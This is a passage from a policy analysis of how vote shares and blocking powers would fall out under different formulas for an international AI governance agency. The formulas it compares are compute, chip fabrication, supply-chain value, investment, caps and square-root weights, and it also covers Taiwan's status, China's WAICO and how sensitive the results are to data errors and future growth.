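The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the part of the World Bank Group that insures investors against political risk, goes further than the IMF. According to Forethought, it adds "parity votes" so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. In a 100-member AI agency, basic votes would have to make up 40% of the total for the United States and China together to have the same number of votes as the other 98 members combined. The United States would then have 43.6% and China 6.4%.

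### Square-root weights

Under square-root weighting, a member with four times as much capacity as another gets only twice as many votes. The agency takes the square root of each member's share of capacity and divides it by the sum of all the square roots:

v_i = 100 × √s_i / Σ√s

Suppose nine other members split the remaining 18% equally, so each has 2% of the compute. The square roots are 8.49 for the United States, 3.16 for China and 1.41 for each of the nine, which add up to 24.38. Dividing each root by this total gives the United States 34.8% of the votes, China 13.0% and each of the others 5.8%. The IMF narrows the gaps between members in the same way, but an exponent of 0.5 narrows them much more than the IMF's 0.95.

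The result depends on how many members share the 18%, even if the total amount of compute stays the same:

| Members sharing the remaining 18% | United States | China | These members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bloc | 53.4% | 19.9% | 26.7% |
| 9 | 34.8% | 13.0% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 28.6% | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 98 | 15.8% | 5.9% | 78.3% |

States therefore have a reason to join separately. One bloc with 18% has a weight of √18, or 4.24, while nine members with 2% each have a combined weight of 9 × √2, or 12.73. In general, n equal members sharing 18% have a combined weight of √(18n), which rises with n. The EU's member states would get far more votes as separate members than as a bloc. Any government that entered two territories of equal capacity as separate members would raise their combined weight by 41%.

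Basic votes create a similar incentive because a bloc receives only one allocation, but the gain is small at the IMF's proportion. Under a purely proportional formula, merging or splitting does not change a bloc's total votes. A treaty with square-root weights would therefore need strict membership rules and would be a poor fit for an agency that wanted the EU to join as one member.

The best-known argument for square-root voting weights is based on population rather than capacity. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed these weights in 1946 for bodies whose members represent populations of different sizes. If citizens vote independently, one person's chance of deciding a national vote falls roughly with the square root of the population. A country with four times as many people as another therefore needs only twice the weight for its citizens to have equal influence in the international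 body. Scholars proposed this method for the Council of the European Union in 2004.

This argument does not work for chips, which have no opinions and no claim to equal influence. Supporters could still defend square-root weights in an AI agency as a compromise between votes in proportion to capacity and one vote per member. But then there would be no reason to prefer an exponent of 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6, and governments would have to bargain over the exponent.

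### Who gains, and what defenders say

The table compares the devices for an agency with eleven members: the United States, China and nine others with 2% of the compute each.

| Formula | United States | China | Each of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to compute | 72.0% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| IMF exponent of 0.95 | 68.9% | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Basic votes at 5.502% | 68.5% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| 40% cap, excess in proportion | 40.0% | 21.4% | 4.3% |
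| 40% cap, excess shared equally | 40.0% | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Square roots | 34.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% |

China should prefer a cap with proportional sharing, which more than doubles its votes. Smaller members gain the most from a square-root formula, and their advantage grows as more of them join. The United States loses vote share under every adjustment, but it loses less than four percentage points under each of the two versions that the IMF uses.

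Defenders of caps can point out that a capped member may still have the most votes, and that other countries have little reason to join an agency that one member controls. The main objection is that the member with the most capacity would no longer get votes in proportion to it. The United States would be giving the agency authority over 72% of the world's compute in return for 40% of the votes, and it could refuse to join.

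The United States' record in the IMF suggests that it might accept a lower vote share in an AI agency on some terms. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has let its IMF share fall over time so that new countries could join, while reducing its financial commitment and protecting its veto over major decisions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* cites evidence that the United States has much more power in the Fund than its vote share implies. The terms of a veto in an AI agency could therefore matter more to American negotiators than a few percentage points of vote share.

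Basic votes are meant to include countries with little capacity. The IMF's 2008 report justified tripling them as a way to give low-income members more say in an institution that advises them. Together with the quota changes, the reform was due to raise the vote shares of 135 countries. Emerging and developing economies as a group were to gain 2.7 percentage points of the votes but only 1.1 points of the quotas. Countries without AI chips could make a similar claim, since decisions about AI would affect them too. Forethought lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting, and basic votes might help because states with some influence may be more willing to follow the rules. If basic votes made up the same proportion of the total as at the IMF, though, a country with no compute would have only 0.055% of the votes in a 100-member agency.

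Giving China more votes has a similar justification. The Congressional Research Service notes that China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes, partly because it was dissatisfied with its share in existing institutions. The Service also reports concerns that more votes could help China advance policies contrary to American interests. Both considerations would apply to an AI agency, and China already has an alternative in WAICO, its new AI organisation.

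Members would need to agree on any blended formula, vote cap or basic votes before the agency starts work, because those who benefit from the existing shares can block later changes. Vestergaard and Wade found that American, European and Japanese interests have repeatedly obstructed proposals at the World Bank for formulas that would update vote shares as economies grow. The Bank's rules also let any shareholder veto a dilution of its voting share during a capital increase.

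## Who can pass and block decisions under each formula

If votes were proportional to the computing power located in each country, the United States could alone pass any decision that needs half or two-thirds of the votes. At a threshold of 75% or 85%, it would need some support from other members, but they could pass nothing without the United States. Formulas based on chip factories would give it much less power, and one of them would let Taiwan decide everything alone.

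### The compute baseline

The United States has 72% of the votes, China has 10%, and the other twelve members share 18%. Together, China and those twelve members have 28%.

That is too little to block a decision at a simple majority or at two-thirds, so the United States decides alone.

At a 75% threshold, the United States is 3 percentage points short. Blocking it takes more than 25 of the other members' 28 points, so China needs the support of members with more than 15 of the remaining 18. Without China, the other twelve cannot block anything. The EU might supply the missing 3 points by itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the EU in March 2025 and 850,000 in the United States. If that ratio holds for all computing power, the EU has about 4% of the votes, and its support would bring the American total to 76%.

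With an 85% threshold, the United States needs 13 more points to pass a decision. China has 10, so at least 3 must come from other members. To block a decision, China needs allies with more than 5 points. The EU has 4, which would leave them about a point short. The twelve smaller members have 18 points together and could block a decision without China, but only if members holding more than 15 of those points agreed.

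Two other ways of counting the same chips reverse some of these results. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. If votes were based on those additions, the United States could pass decisions alone at a 75% threshold. 何 also reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If votes were based on chip count, China could block decisions alone at an 85% threshold, and the United States would probably have about 66%, just too little to pass decisions alone at a two-thirds threshold.

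The attribution rule matters less than these two choices unless it assigns votes by owner or chip supplier. Assigning votes by user, with illustrative shares of 73% for the United States and 9% for China, produces the same vetoes as assigning them by location. The United States can pass decisions alone at the 75% threshold if votes are assigned by owner, and at all four thresholds if they are assigned by chip supplier.

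### Results for every formula

In the table, "alone" means that one member can pass decisions by itself and the others cannot block them. "Veto" lists the members that can each block a decision by themselves. "Group" is a blocking group with the fewest possible members, excluding the largest member. Where members have no separate estimates, the table gives the percentage points the group needs from them.

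| Formula and largest vote shares | More than half | Two-thirds | 75% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location: US 72%, China 10% | US alone | US alone | Veto: US. Group: China and more than 15 of the others' 18 points | Veto: US. Group: China and more than 5 points |
| Compute by owner: US 82–87%, China 5% | US alone | US alone | US alone | US alone if it has 85%. If it has 82%, veto: US. Group: China and more than 10 of the others' 13 points |
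| All wafers: China 30%, Taiwan 17%, South Korea 16%, Japan 14%, US 9% | Veto: none. Group: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and any other region | Veto: none. Group: Taiwan, South Korea and any other region | Veto: China. Group: any two of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Veto: China, Taiwan, South Korea. Group: Taiwan or South Korea by itself |
| Logic below 20 nm: Taiwan 45%, US 24%, China 11%, South Korea 11% | Veto: none. Group: US, China, South Korea and about half of the others' 8 points | Veto: Taiwan. Group: US with China or South Korea | Veto: Taiwan. Group: US with China or South Korea | Veto: Taiwan, US. Group: US by itself |
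| AI processors by location: Taiwan 87%, US 10% | Taiwan alone | Taiwan alone | Taiwan alone | Taiwan alone |
| Supply chain by value added: US 38%, South Korea and Japan 12% each, Taiwan, China and the EU 11% each | Veto: none. Group: all five of the others named | Veto: US. Group: South Korea, Japan and one of the other three | Veto: US. Group: any three of the five | Veto: US. Group: any two of the five |
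| Five equal supply-chain stages: Taiwan 39%, US 25%, Netherlands 20%, South Korea 14% | Veto: none. Group: US, Netherlands and South Korea | Veto: Taiwan. Group: any two of those three | Veto: Taiwan, US. Group: US by itself | Veto: Taiwan, US, Netherlands. Group: US or Netherlands by itself |
| Private AI funding: US 82.9%, China 3.6% | US alone | US alone | US alone | Veto: US. Group: China and more than 11.4 of the others' 13.5 points |
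| Equal blend of compute, all wafers and private funding: US 54.8%, China 14.5% | US alone | Veto: US. Group: China and more than 18.8 points | Veto: US. Group: China and more than 10.5 points | Veto: US. Group: China and more than 0.5 points |
| Compute with a 40% cap, excess shared in proportion: US 40%, China 21.4%, nine others 4.3% each | Veto: none. Group: China and seven of the nine | Veto: US. Group: China and three of the nine | Veto: US. Group: China and one of the nine | Veto: US, China. Group: China by itself |

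### Factories, supply chains and investment

When the formula counts all chip factories, no member can pass a decision alone at any threshold. China's 30% gives it a sole veto at 75% but not at two-thirds, where it is 3.4 points short. Taiwan and South Korea together have 33.2%, slightly too little to block a decision at two-thirds. At 85%, three governments could each block a decision alone, but the United States, with 9%, could not.

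If votes are based on AI processor output, Taiwan holds 87% and can pass decisions alone even with an 85% threshold. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, a company that traces the ownership of Chinese firms, gives a similar split for 2025: about 90% for Taiwan, 6% for South Korea, 3% for the United States and 1% for China. Taiwan's share depends on where TSMC makes its chips. If TSMC and Chinese factories make all AI processors and China's share is 3%, Taiwan falls below 85% once TSMC makes more than about an eighth of its AI processors in Arizona, and loses its majority once TSMC makes nearly half of them there.

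Under value added, the United States has by far the largest share but cannot pass even ordinary decisions alone. Its 38% plus the 12% held by either South Korea or Japan comes to almost exactly half, so the rounded data can't show whether either pair could pass one. The United States can pass ordinary decisions with any two of the five other large members.

Votes could also be based on AI-related exports. The Asset, an Asian financial magazine, cites figures from the trade insurer Allianz Trade that put China's share of the world total at 18%, Taiwan's at 12%, Hong Kong's at 11%, Singapore's at 7%, South Korea's at 6%, Malaysia's at 4% and Japan's at 3%. With these shares, China could block decisions alone under an 85% threshold, and under a 75% threshold too if Hong Kong's exports counted as China's. Singapore and Malaysia would together have 11%, about the same as Taiwan has by value added.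 However, this formula would favor trading hubs, because several countries can export the same chip before anyone uses it.

Investment formulas favour the United States under most definitions. With 82.9% of private funding, it would be 2.1 points short of the 85% needed to pass decisions alone under that threshold. China could supply those points, as could the United Kingdom and India together. The 2026 estimates of capital spending give the United States 67–79%, enough to pass decisions alone at a two-thirds threshold but possibly not at 75%. China's 14–17% may be enough to block decisions alone at an 85% threshold.

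A formula based on governments' own AI investments could give two much smaller members a majority of the votes. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed "sovereign AI" investment, meaning spending on national AI projects. Together they could pass ordinary decisions but would fall just short of a two-thirds threshold. The ten largest spenders have about 90%, so all other countries combined could not block a decision even if passing it required 85% of the votes. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and American companies take part in four-fifths of those. Much of this spending would therefore earn votes for governments that rely on American technology.

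### Voting power and powerless members

Calculating a Banzhaf index under the compute formula requires a separate vote share for every member. The figures below use the eleven-member agency from the previous section, in which nine smaller members each have 2% of the vote.

At a 75% threshold, the United States needs either China or any two of the nine smaller members to pass a decision. The other ten members can form 1,024 combinations, and the United States wins with 1,014 of them, losing only when it has no partner or just one of the nine. It is critical in all 1,014 winning coalitions because the others cannot pass anything without it. China is critical in the 10 coalitions where at most one of the nine has joined it and the United States. Each of the nine is critical in 8, when China is absent and exactly one other small member has joined. The counts add up to 1,014 + 10 + 9 × 8 = 1,096,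 so the United States has 1,014/1,096, or 92.5%, of the voting power.

| Threshold | US, no cap | China, no cap | Each of the nine, no cap | US, 40% cap | China, 40% cap | Each of the nine, 40% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 100% | 0% | 0% | 61.0% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Two-thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 30.0% | 29.8% | 4.5% |
| 85% | 41.3% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 7.3% |

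Without a cap, China has 10% of the votes but less than 1% of the voting power at a 75% threshold, hardly more than a member with 2% of the votes. At an 85% threshold, China has over a third of the voting power. To pass a decision, the United States then needs China and two of the nine other members, or seven of the nine if China refuses.

A 40% cap with a two-thirds threshold produces exactly the same power indices as no cap with an 85% threshold, because the same coalitions win under both. American negotiators who objected to a cap on principle could accept the higher threshold instead and have the same power.

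The cap helps China less in ordinary decisions than might be expected from its 21.4% of the votes. China has five times as many votes as each of the nine other members, but less than twice as much power over the outcome. The United States can reach a majority with either China or any three of the nine, so it seldom needs China.

How the excess votes are divided also affects who has a veto. If the nine and China each receive an equal part of the excess, China has 13.2% of the votes instead of 21.4% and can no longer block a decision alone when 85% is required. It can still block one with any one of the nine.

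The formula with five equal supply-chain stages gives stranger results:

| Threshold | Taiwan (39.4% of votes) | US (25.4%) | Netherlands (20%) | South Korea (14%) | China (1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 85% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

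Under simple majority voting, the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea have equal power even though their vote shares range from 14% to 25%. Taiwan can pass a decision with the support of any one of them, while the three can pass one without Taiwan only if they all agree.

China has no voting power at the first three thresholds but has as much as South Korea at 85%. Taiwan, the United States and the Netherlands have 84.8% of the vote between them, so they need either South Korea's 14 points or China's 1.2 to reach 85%. If South Korea made more than 75% of HBM, instead of the assumed 70%, its vote share would pass 15%. It could then block decisions alone, and China would again have no voting power.

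When all wafers count, every member has some power. If each of the seven regions in SEMI's data votes as one member, China has 35.6% of the power at a simple majority, Taiwan and South Korea have 15.3% each, Japan has 11.9%, and Southeast Asia has 5.1%. The United States and the Europe and Middle East region have 8.5% each, although the United States has slightly more votes.

When one member can decide alone, all the others are powerless, whatever their vote shares. Under compute by location, China is powerless at a simple majority and at two-thirds. Under AI processor output, the United States, China and the Netherlands are powerless at every threshold. A larger vote share would not help a powerless member unless it reduced the leading member's share to below the threshold.

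### Groups that might vote together

Some groups have more reason to cooperate than others. The table gives each group's combined vote share and the thresholds at which it can block a decision.

| Formula | EU, including the Netherlands | Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | China, UAE and Saudi Arabia | All members except the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location | About 4%: none | Under 15%: none | About 11%: none | 28%: 75% and 85% |
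| All wafers | 6%: none | 30–31%: 75% and 85% | 30%: 75% and 85% | 91%: all four |
| Supply chain by value added | 11%: none | 26–27%: 75% and 85% | 11%: none | 62%: all four |
| Five equal stages | 20%: 85% | 34%: two-thirds, 75% and 85% | 1%: none | 75%: all four |
| Private AI funding | 3–4%: none | About 1%: none | 4%: none | 17%: 85% |
| Equal blend with all wafers | About 5%: none | At least 10%: probably none | About 15%: possibly 85% | 45%: two-thirds, 75% and 85% |

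The EU can block decisions by itself only under the five-stage formula. All of its votes under that formula come from the Netherlands, which could block decisions alone at the 85% threshold. If votes are allocated by value added, the EU could block a decision at that threshold with any one of South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or China.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are stronger as a group. If votes follow value added, South Korea and Japan together have about 24%, just too little to block decisions that need 75% to pass, but the Netherlands' 2–3% gives the group enough. If the five stages count equally, the Netherlands and South Korea together have 34% and can block decisions even at a two-thirds threshold, though Japan has no votes. The group has little power under the blended formula unless the agency adds the five stages as a fourth measure with a quarter of the weight. The three countries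 would then have at least 16% and could block decisions at an 85% threshold.

China would gain very little from an alliance with the UAE and Saudi Arabia if the agency counted only working chips. The UAE has at most about 1% of the world's computing power and Saudi Arabia probably has less, so the three would have about 11% of the vote, 4 points short of the 15% needed to block a decision that requires an 85% majority. Under the blended formula, China would have 14.5% and need only half a point more. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could provide about 0.6 points if the UAE's share of computing power is close to 1%.

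Counting planned data centres would give the Gulf states much more voting power. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries using Epoch's data on AI clusters but, like Voronoi's ranking, seems to count planned sites as working ones. If the top six countries in this ranking formed an agency and the treaty used its figures, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would together have 38% of the votes. They could then block any decision requiring a two-thirds majority without China's help.

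The Gulf states probably would not side with China anyway. The United States signed AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, and Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the deals reinforced American leadership in AI. The United States later relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after the UAE's support in the Iran conflict, according to a report that appeared alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still need American export licences for their largest projects, and opposing the United States in an important vote could put those licences at risk.

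A group of every member except the United States is the least likely of the four to form, but it shows the most opposition the United States could face. Under the compute formula, this group could block decisions that need 75% or 85% of the vote but could not pass any. If all wafers count, it could pass decisions at every threshold. It has 62% of the vote by value added, which is enough only for ordinary decisions. Under five equal stages it has 74.6%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority but 0.4 points short of 75%.

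### If Taiwan cannot join

Taiwan might be unable to join an agency linked to the United Nations, where it has had no seat since 1971. That year the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the government in Beijing as China's only legitimate representative and expelled the representatives of the government in Taipei. The resolution doesn't mention Taiwan by name, and governments disagree about what it means for the island's legal status.

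The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits separate customs territories as well as states, provided they control their own trade policy. Taiwan joined in January 2002, a few weeks after China, as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. It is a full member, but other members did not have to recognise it as a state. An AI treaty could use similar wording, perhaps admitting any territory that regulates its own chip exports, although China could still object.

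Without Taiwan, the agency has to divide fabrication votes among the remaining members:

| Member | All wafers, with Taiwan | All wafers, without Taiwan | Logic below 20 nm, with Taiwan | Logic below 20 nm, without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 17% | – | 45% | – |
| China | 30% | 36% | 11% | 20% |
| South Korea | 16% | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| Japan | 14% | 17% | Part of "All others" | Part of "All others" |
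| United States | 9% | 11% | 24% | 44% |
| All others | 13% | 16% | 8% | 15% |

When all wafers count, excluding Taiwan gives China a sole veto at the two-thirds threshold and Japan one at 85%. The United States benefits most from the exclusion when only advanced logic counts. It already has a sole veto at 85% with Taiwan as a member, and it gains one at two-thirds and 75% without Taiwan. China and South Korea also gain vetoes at 85% under this formula.

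Leaving Taiwan out has a larger and less predictable effect on votes by AI processor output, because members would divide only the small share of production outside Taiwan. If TSMC makes a tenth of its AI processors in Arizona and China makes 3% of the world total, the United States has 76% of the votes by location and China has 24%, so the United States can decide alone at a 75% threshold. With WireScreen's figures, South Korea has 60%, the United States 30% and China 10%, so South Korea can decide alone by simple majority. If the agency counted production by company headquarters, Huawei's output would give China nearly all the votes. Because the results vary this much, processor output is not a sound basis for votes in an agency without Taiwan.

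A formula that weights five supply-chain stages equally has the same problem. No member would supply advanced packaging. If the agency dropped that stage and recalculated the other four, China would hold the entire share for AI processor fabrication. Its vote share would rise from 1.2% to 25.8%, enough to block alone any decision that requires 75% of the vote.

Third, the agency could count Taiwan's factories as part of China's capacity. China would then have 47% of the votes if shares were based on all wafers. If they were based on advanced logic, it would have 56% and could pass ordinary decisions alone. If they were based on AI processor output, it would have about 90% and could decide alone at every threshold. The government in Beijing would hold votes based on factories it does not control, and the United States would be very unlikely to join on those terms.

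### If China or the United States stays out

Without China, the United States has 80% of the votes under the compute formula, and the other twelve members share 20%. The United States can then pass decisions alone at a 75% threshold, whereas with China as a member it needs 3 percentage points from others. At an 85% threshold, it needs 5 points instead of 13, and its opponents need more than 15 of the other members' 20 points to block a decision.

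China's absence matters even more at the top threshold when votes are based on private funding. China holds only 3.6% of these votes, but without it the American share rises from 82.9% to 86.0%. The United States can then decide alone at all four thresholds, and no other member can affect the outcome.

China already has its own organisation, WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 and which gives each member one vote. China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO will help developing countries gain access to AI, match suppliers with users and support the UN's work on AI. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out.

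*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 WAICO members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and South Africa. A Chinese research centre estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population, but SESEC notes that most have limited technological capabilities. Oman is the only Gulf monarchy that is a member. The United States, the EU states, Japan and South Korea are not members. China and Malaysia are the only members among the twelve countries and territories listed separately in the calculations here.

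China would dominate WAICO if it weighted votes by compute. China has 10% of the world's computing power, and all countries other than the United States and China have 18%, of which the EU has about 4 percentage points. Even if WAICO's other members had all of the remaining 14 points, China would have 10 of 24, or 42% of the votes. Japan, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and other non-members have some of those 14 points, so China could well have a majority.

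Under WAICO's actual rules, China has one vote in 38, or 2.6%. If every member voted, a decision would need 26 votes and any 13 members could block it. If only the quorum of 26 took part, a decision would need 18 votes and any nine of those members could block it. China therefore has the same formal power as Lesotho or Dominica, though it will have other kinds of influence as founder and host. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will become genuinely pluralistic or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

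China could belong to both WAICO and a weighted agency. With 10% of the agency's votes under the compute formula, it would have no power if decisions needed a two-thirds majority and almost none if they needed 75%. It would have much more reason to join the agency if decisions needed 85%, or if the treaty capped the American share.

If the United States refused to join, China would have 10 of the remaining 28 points, or 35.7% of the compute votes. It could not pass anything alone, but it would have a sole veto at the two-thirds, 75% and 85% thresholds. The agency's members would have only 28% of the world's AI computing power, so most of the chips would be outside its authority.

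## How data errors and future growth would change the results

With 72% of the compute, the United States is 5.3 percentage points above the two-thirds threshold and 3 points below the 75% threshold. An error large enough to move its share across either threshold would change what it can pass alone. Some results for other formulas are much further from a threshold, and a few are almost at one.

### How far each share can move

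If a member's share is s% and the others' capacity stays the same, its capacity must change by this factor for its share to reach q%:

k = q × (100 − s) / (s × (100 − q))

The United States' vote share would reach 75% if its true compute were 17% higher than estimated (k = 1.17). Its share would fall to two-thirds if its true compute were 22% lower than estimated.

Errors that change every country's total by the same percentage don't affect vote shares. Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for many of its chip sales estimates, but these overstate the uncertainty in vote shares. For Google's TPU chips, the top of the range is about 700,000 H100-equivalents above the central estimate. If all those extra chips were in the United States at the end of 2025, the American share would be 72.9%.

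Crediting chips to the wrong country matters more, because it changes two countries' shares at once. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, and they believe that re-exports from the United States were the largest source. At 0.8 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that is 1.2 to 2 million, or 3–4% of the world's stock in mid-2026. If Epoch counted all of them as American, correcting the error would lower the American share to 68–69% and raise China's to 13–14%. Neither country would cross a voting threshold, but an error of 2.4 million H100-equivalents would end the American two-thirds majority and give China a veto over decisions that require 85%.

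The table compares each leading member's margins with other estimates of its share. These estimates differ in their definitions as well as their data.

| Formula | Largest share | Points down to the next line | Points up to the next line | Other estimates | Results that hold across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location | US 72% | 5.3 | 3.0 | 66–78% | US alone at more than half |
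| Compute by owner | US 82–87% | Range includes 85% | Range includes 85% | 74–95% | US alone up to two-thirds |
| All wafers | China 30% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 21–36% | China veto at 85% |
| Logic below 20 nm | Taiwan 45% | 11.7 | 5.0 | 45–69% | Taiwan veto at two-thirds and above |
| AI processors by location | Taiwan 87% | 2.0 | – | 87–90% | Taiwan alone at all four thresholds |
| Supply chain by value added | US 38% | 4.7 | 12 | 38–40% | US veto at two-thirds and above |
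| Five equal stages | Taiwan 39.4% | 6.1 | 10.6 | 25–39% | Taiwan veto at 85% |
| Private AI funding | US 82.9% | 7.9 | 2.1 | 76–84% | US alone up to 75% |
| Equal blend with all wafers | US 54.8% | 4.8 | 11.9 | 49.5–60% | US veto at two-thirds and above |

Taiwan's result for AI processors is less certain than it looks, because both estimates assume that TSMC makes few of them in Arizona. Its veto under the logic formula is more certain, because a narrower definition of advanced logic would only increase its share. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, puts Taiwan's share of capacity for the most complex logic chips at 92%.

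China's veto at 75% under the wafer formula depends on which capacity figure is used. Yole Group's figure of 21% for mid-2025 would remove it. Kotasthane's figure of 12 to 13 million wafers a month, combined with SEMI's figures for everyone else, would give China 34–36% and a veto at two-thirds as well. South Korea would lose its veto at 85% once China's capacity passed 12.4 million wafers a month, even if Korean capacity stayed the same.

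The range for private funding shows the effect of a revision as large as the one Quid made to its 2023 data, which raised the world total by 8.7%. The American share would fall to 76.3% if all the added money belonged to other countries, and would rise to 84.3%, still just short of 85%, if it were all American.

Under the blended formula, American compute could fall from 72% to 57.6% before the United States lost its majority, because compute has only a third of the weight. But China would reach 15% of the votes if its share of compute rose from 10% to 11.4%. That share is estimated at 8–13%, so it is unclear from the data whether China could veto decisions that require 85% of the votes.

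### One error changes every share

Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute, China has 10 and all other members have 18. Then inspectors find that China has 20:

| Member | Units before | Vote share before | Units after | Vote share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 72.0% | 72 | 65.5% |
| China | 10 | 10.0% | 20 | 18.2% |
| All others | 18 | 18.0% | 18 | 16.4% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 110 | 100% |

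If China's capacity doubles, its vote share rises by only 82%. The United States can no longer pass decisions alone under a two-thirds threshold, and China can block them alone under an 85% threshold. The other members lose 1.6 percentage points of vote share, even though their own figures stay the same.

A smaller error would be enough to change which countries can pass or block decisions. China gains its veto if it has more than 15.9 units, and the United States loses its two-thirds majority if China has more than 18. If China had only 5 units, the American share would rise to 75.8%, enough to pass decisions alone under a 75% threshold. This is realistic, since Chinese companies' legal holdings were about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

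New chip exports could have a similar effect to correcting a data error. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculates that filling Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much AI computing power as China could make in a year. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that its flagship chip has half the computing power of an H100. On those figures, the orders would be equal to as many as 3 million H100s.

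If these chips would otherwise have gone to American buyers already counted in the mid-2026 stock, the American share would fall to 65.2%. If Nvidia made them on top of its supply to everyone else, the American share would be 67.4%, just above two-thirds. China would have more than 15% in both cases. US rules require exporters to certify that sales to China won't reduce supply to American customers, so the American share depends on whether that certification is accurate.

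### Compute shares around 2030

Errors in today's data will matter less as the stock of computing capacity grows. Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 by 2031. On those figures, more than nine-tenths of the 2031 capacity will have been added after the start of 2026, so a five-point error in the initial shares would shift the 2031 shares by less than half a point, unless later data repeated the error.

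The American share could cross 75% much sooner. Total compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. If the United States kept taking 78% of new compute, as it reportedly did in the first half of 2026, its share would reach 75% in spring 2027.

Forecasts for later years are much less certain. Europe 2031 projects that China will have about 15% of AI capacity in 2031, Europe 5% and all other countries except the United States 11%, which leaves 69% for the United States. These shares are based on capacity in gigawatts. China currently has 11.5% of the world total in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power. If that difference persists, the forecast implies that the United States will have 76% of computing power and China 7%.

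Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, forecasts the ratio of US compute to the compute Chinese companies can use in 2030, instead of national shares. It forecasts a ratio of three to five if Washington lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through US cloud companies, and five to seventeen if Washington tightens and enforces controls. The range within each scenario depends on how much China expands its own chip production.

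To turn these ratios into votes, the table assumes that all other countries together have 16%, as in Europe 2031's main forecast.

| Forecast for 2030 or 2031 | United States | China | All others | US decides alone at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031, by power | 69% | 15% | 16% | Half and two-thirds |
| Europe 2031, converted to computing power | 76% | 7% | 18% | Half, two-thirds and 75% |
| Europe 2031, if Europe triples its share, by power | 60% | 13–14% | 26–27% | Half |
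| Rhodium, ratio of 3 | 63% | 21% | 16% | Half |
| Rhodium, ratio of 5 | 70% | 14% | 16% | Half and two-thirds |
| Rhodium, ratio of 17 | 79% | 5% | 16% | Half, two-thirds and 75% |

The United States would hold about 60% of the vote in the low case and about 79% in the high case. It could decide ordinary questions alone throughout this range, but the forecasts leave it uncertain whether it could also do so when a decision requires two-thirds or 75% of the vote. If the other countries hold 16%, the United States needs just under four times China's compute to reach two-thirds and more than eight times to reach 75%.

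Rhodium counts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so its ratios fit a formula based on use better than one based on location.

Huawei's production is one reason to doubt that China will reach 15%. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and total output until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of processor circuitry, but won't do this in its AI chips until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory, its output could fall from less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028.

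If China received only 2% of new compute while the world's stock grew tenfold, its share would fall from 10% to 2.8%. To reach a 15% share measured by power, China would need to install about 15% of all new capacity. Most of that capacity would have to come from imports or far higher domestic production.

Forecasts based on known projects are of little help in estimating how future growth would change national vote shares. The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters because it had too little information about Chinese projects up to 2030.

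### Data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere

Epoch AI lists 20 million H100-equivalents for the UAE's planned five-gigawatt campus. If these were added to the mid-2026 stock, they would make up almost a third of the world's compute. But the campus is due in 2030, and the world total should be far larger by then.

The table compares published plans with Europe 2031's total of 370 gigawatts. The low case counts only operating sites and projects where work has begun, while the high case counts everything developers have announced. A dash means there is no separate figure.

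| Member or region | Operating | Construction begun | Announced total | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 470,000 H100-equivalents | 1 GW | 5 GW | 0.4% | 1.4% |
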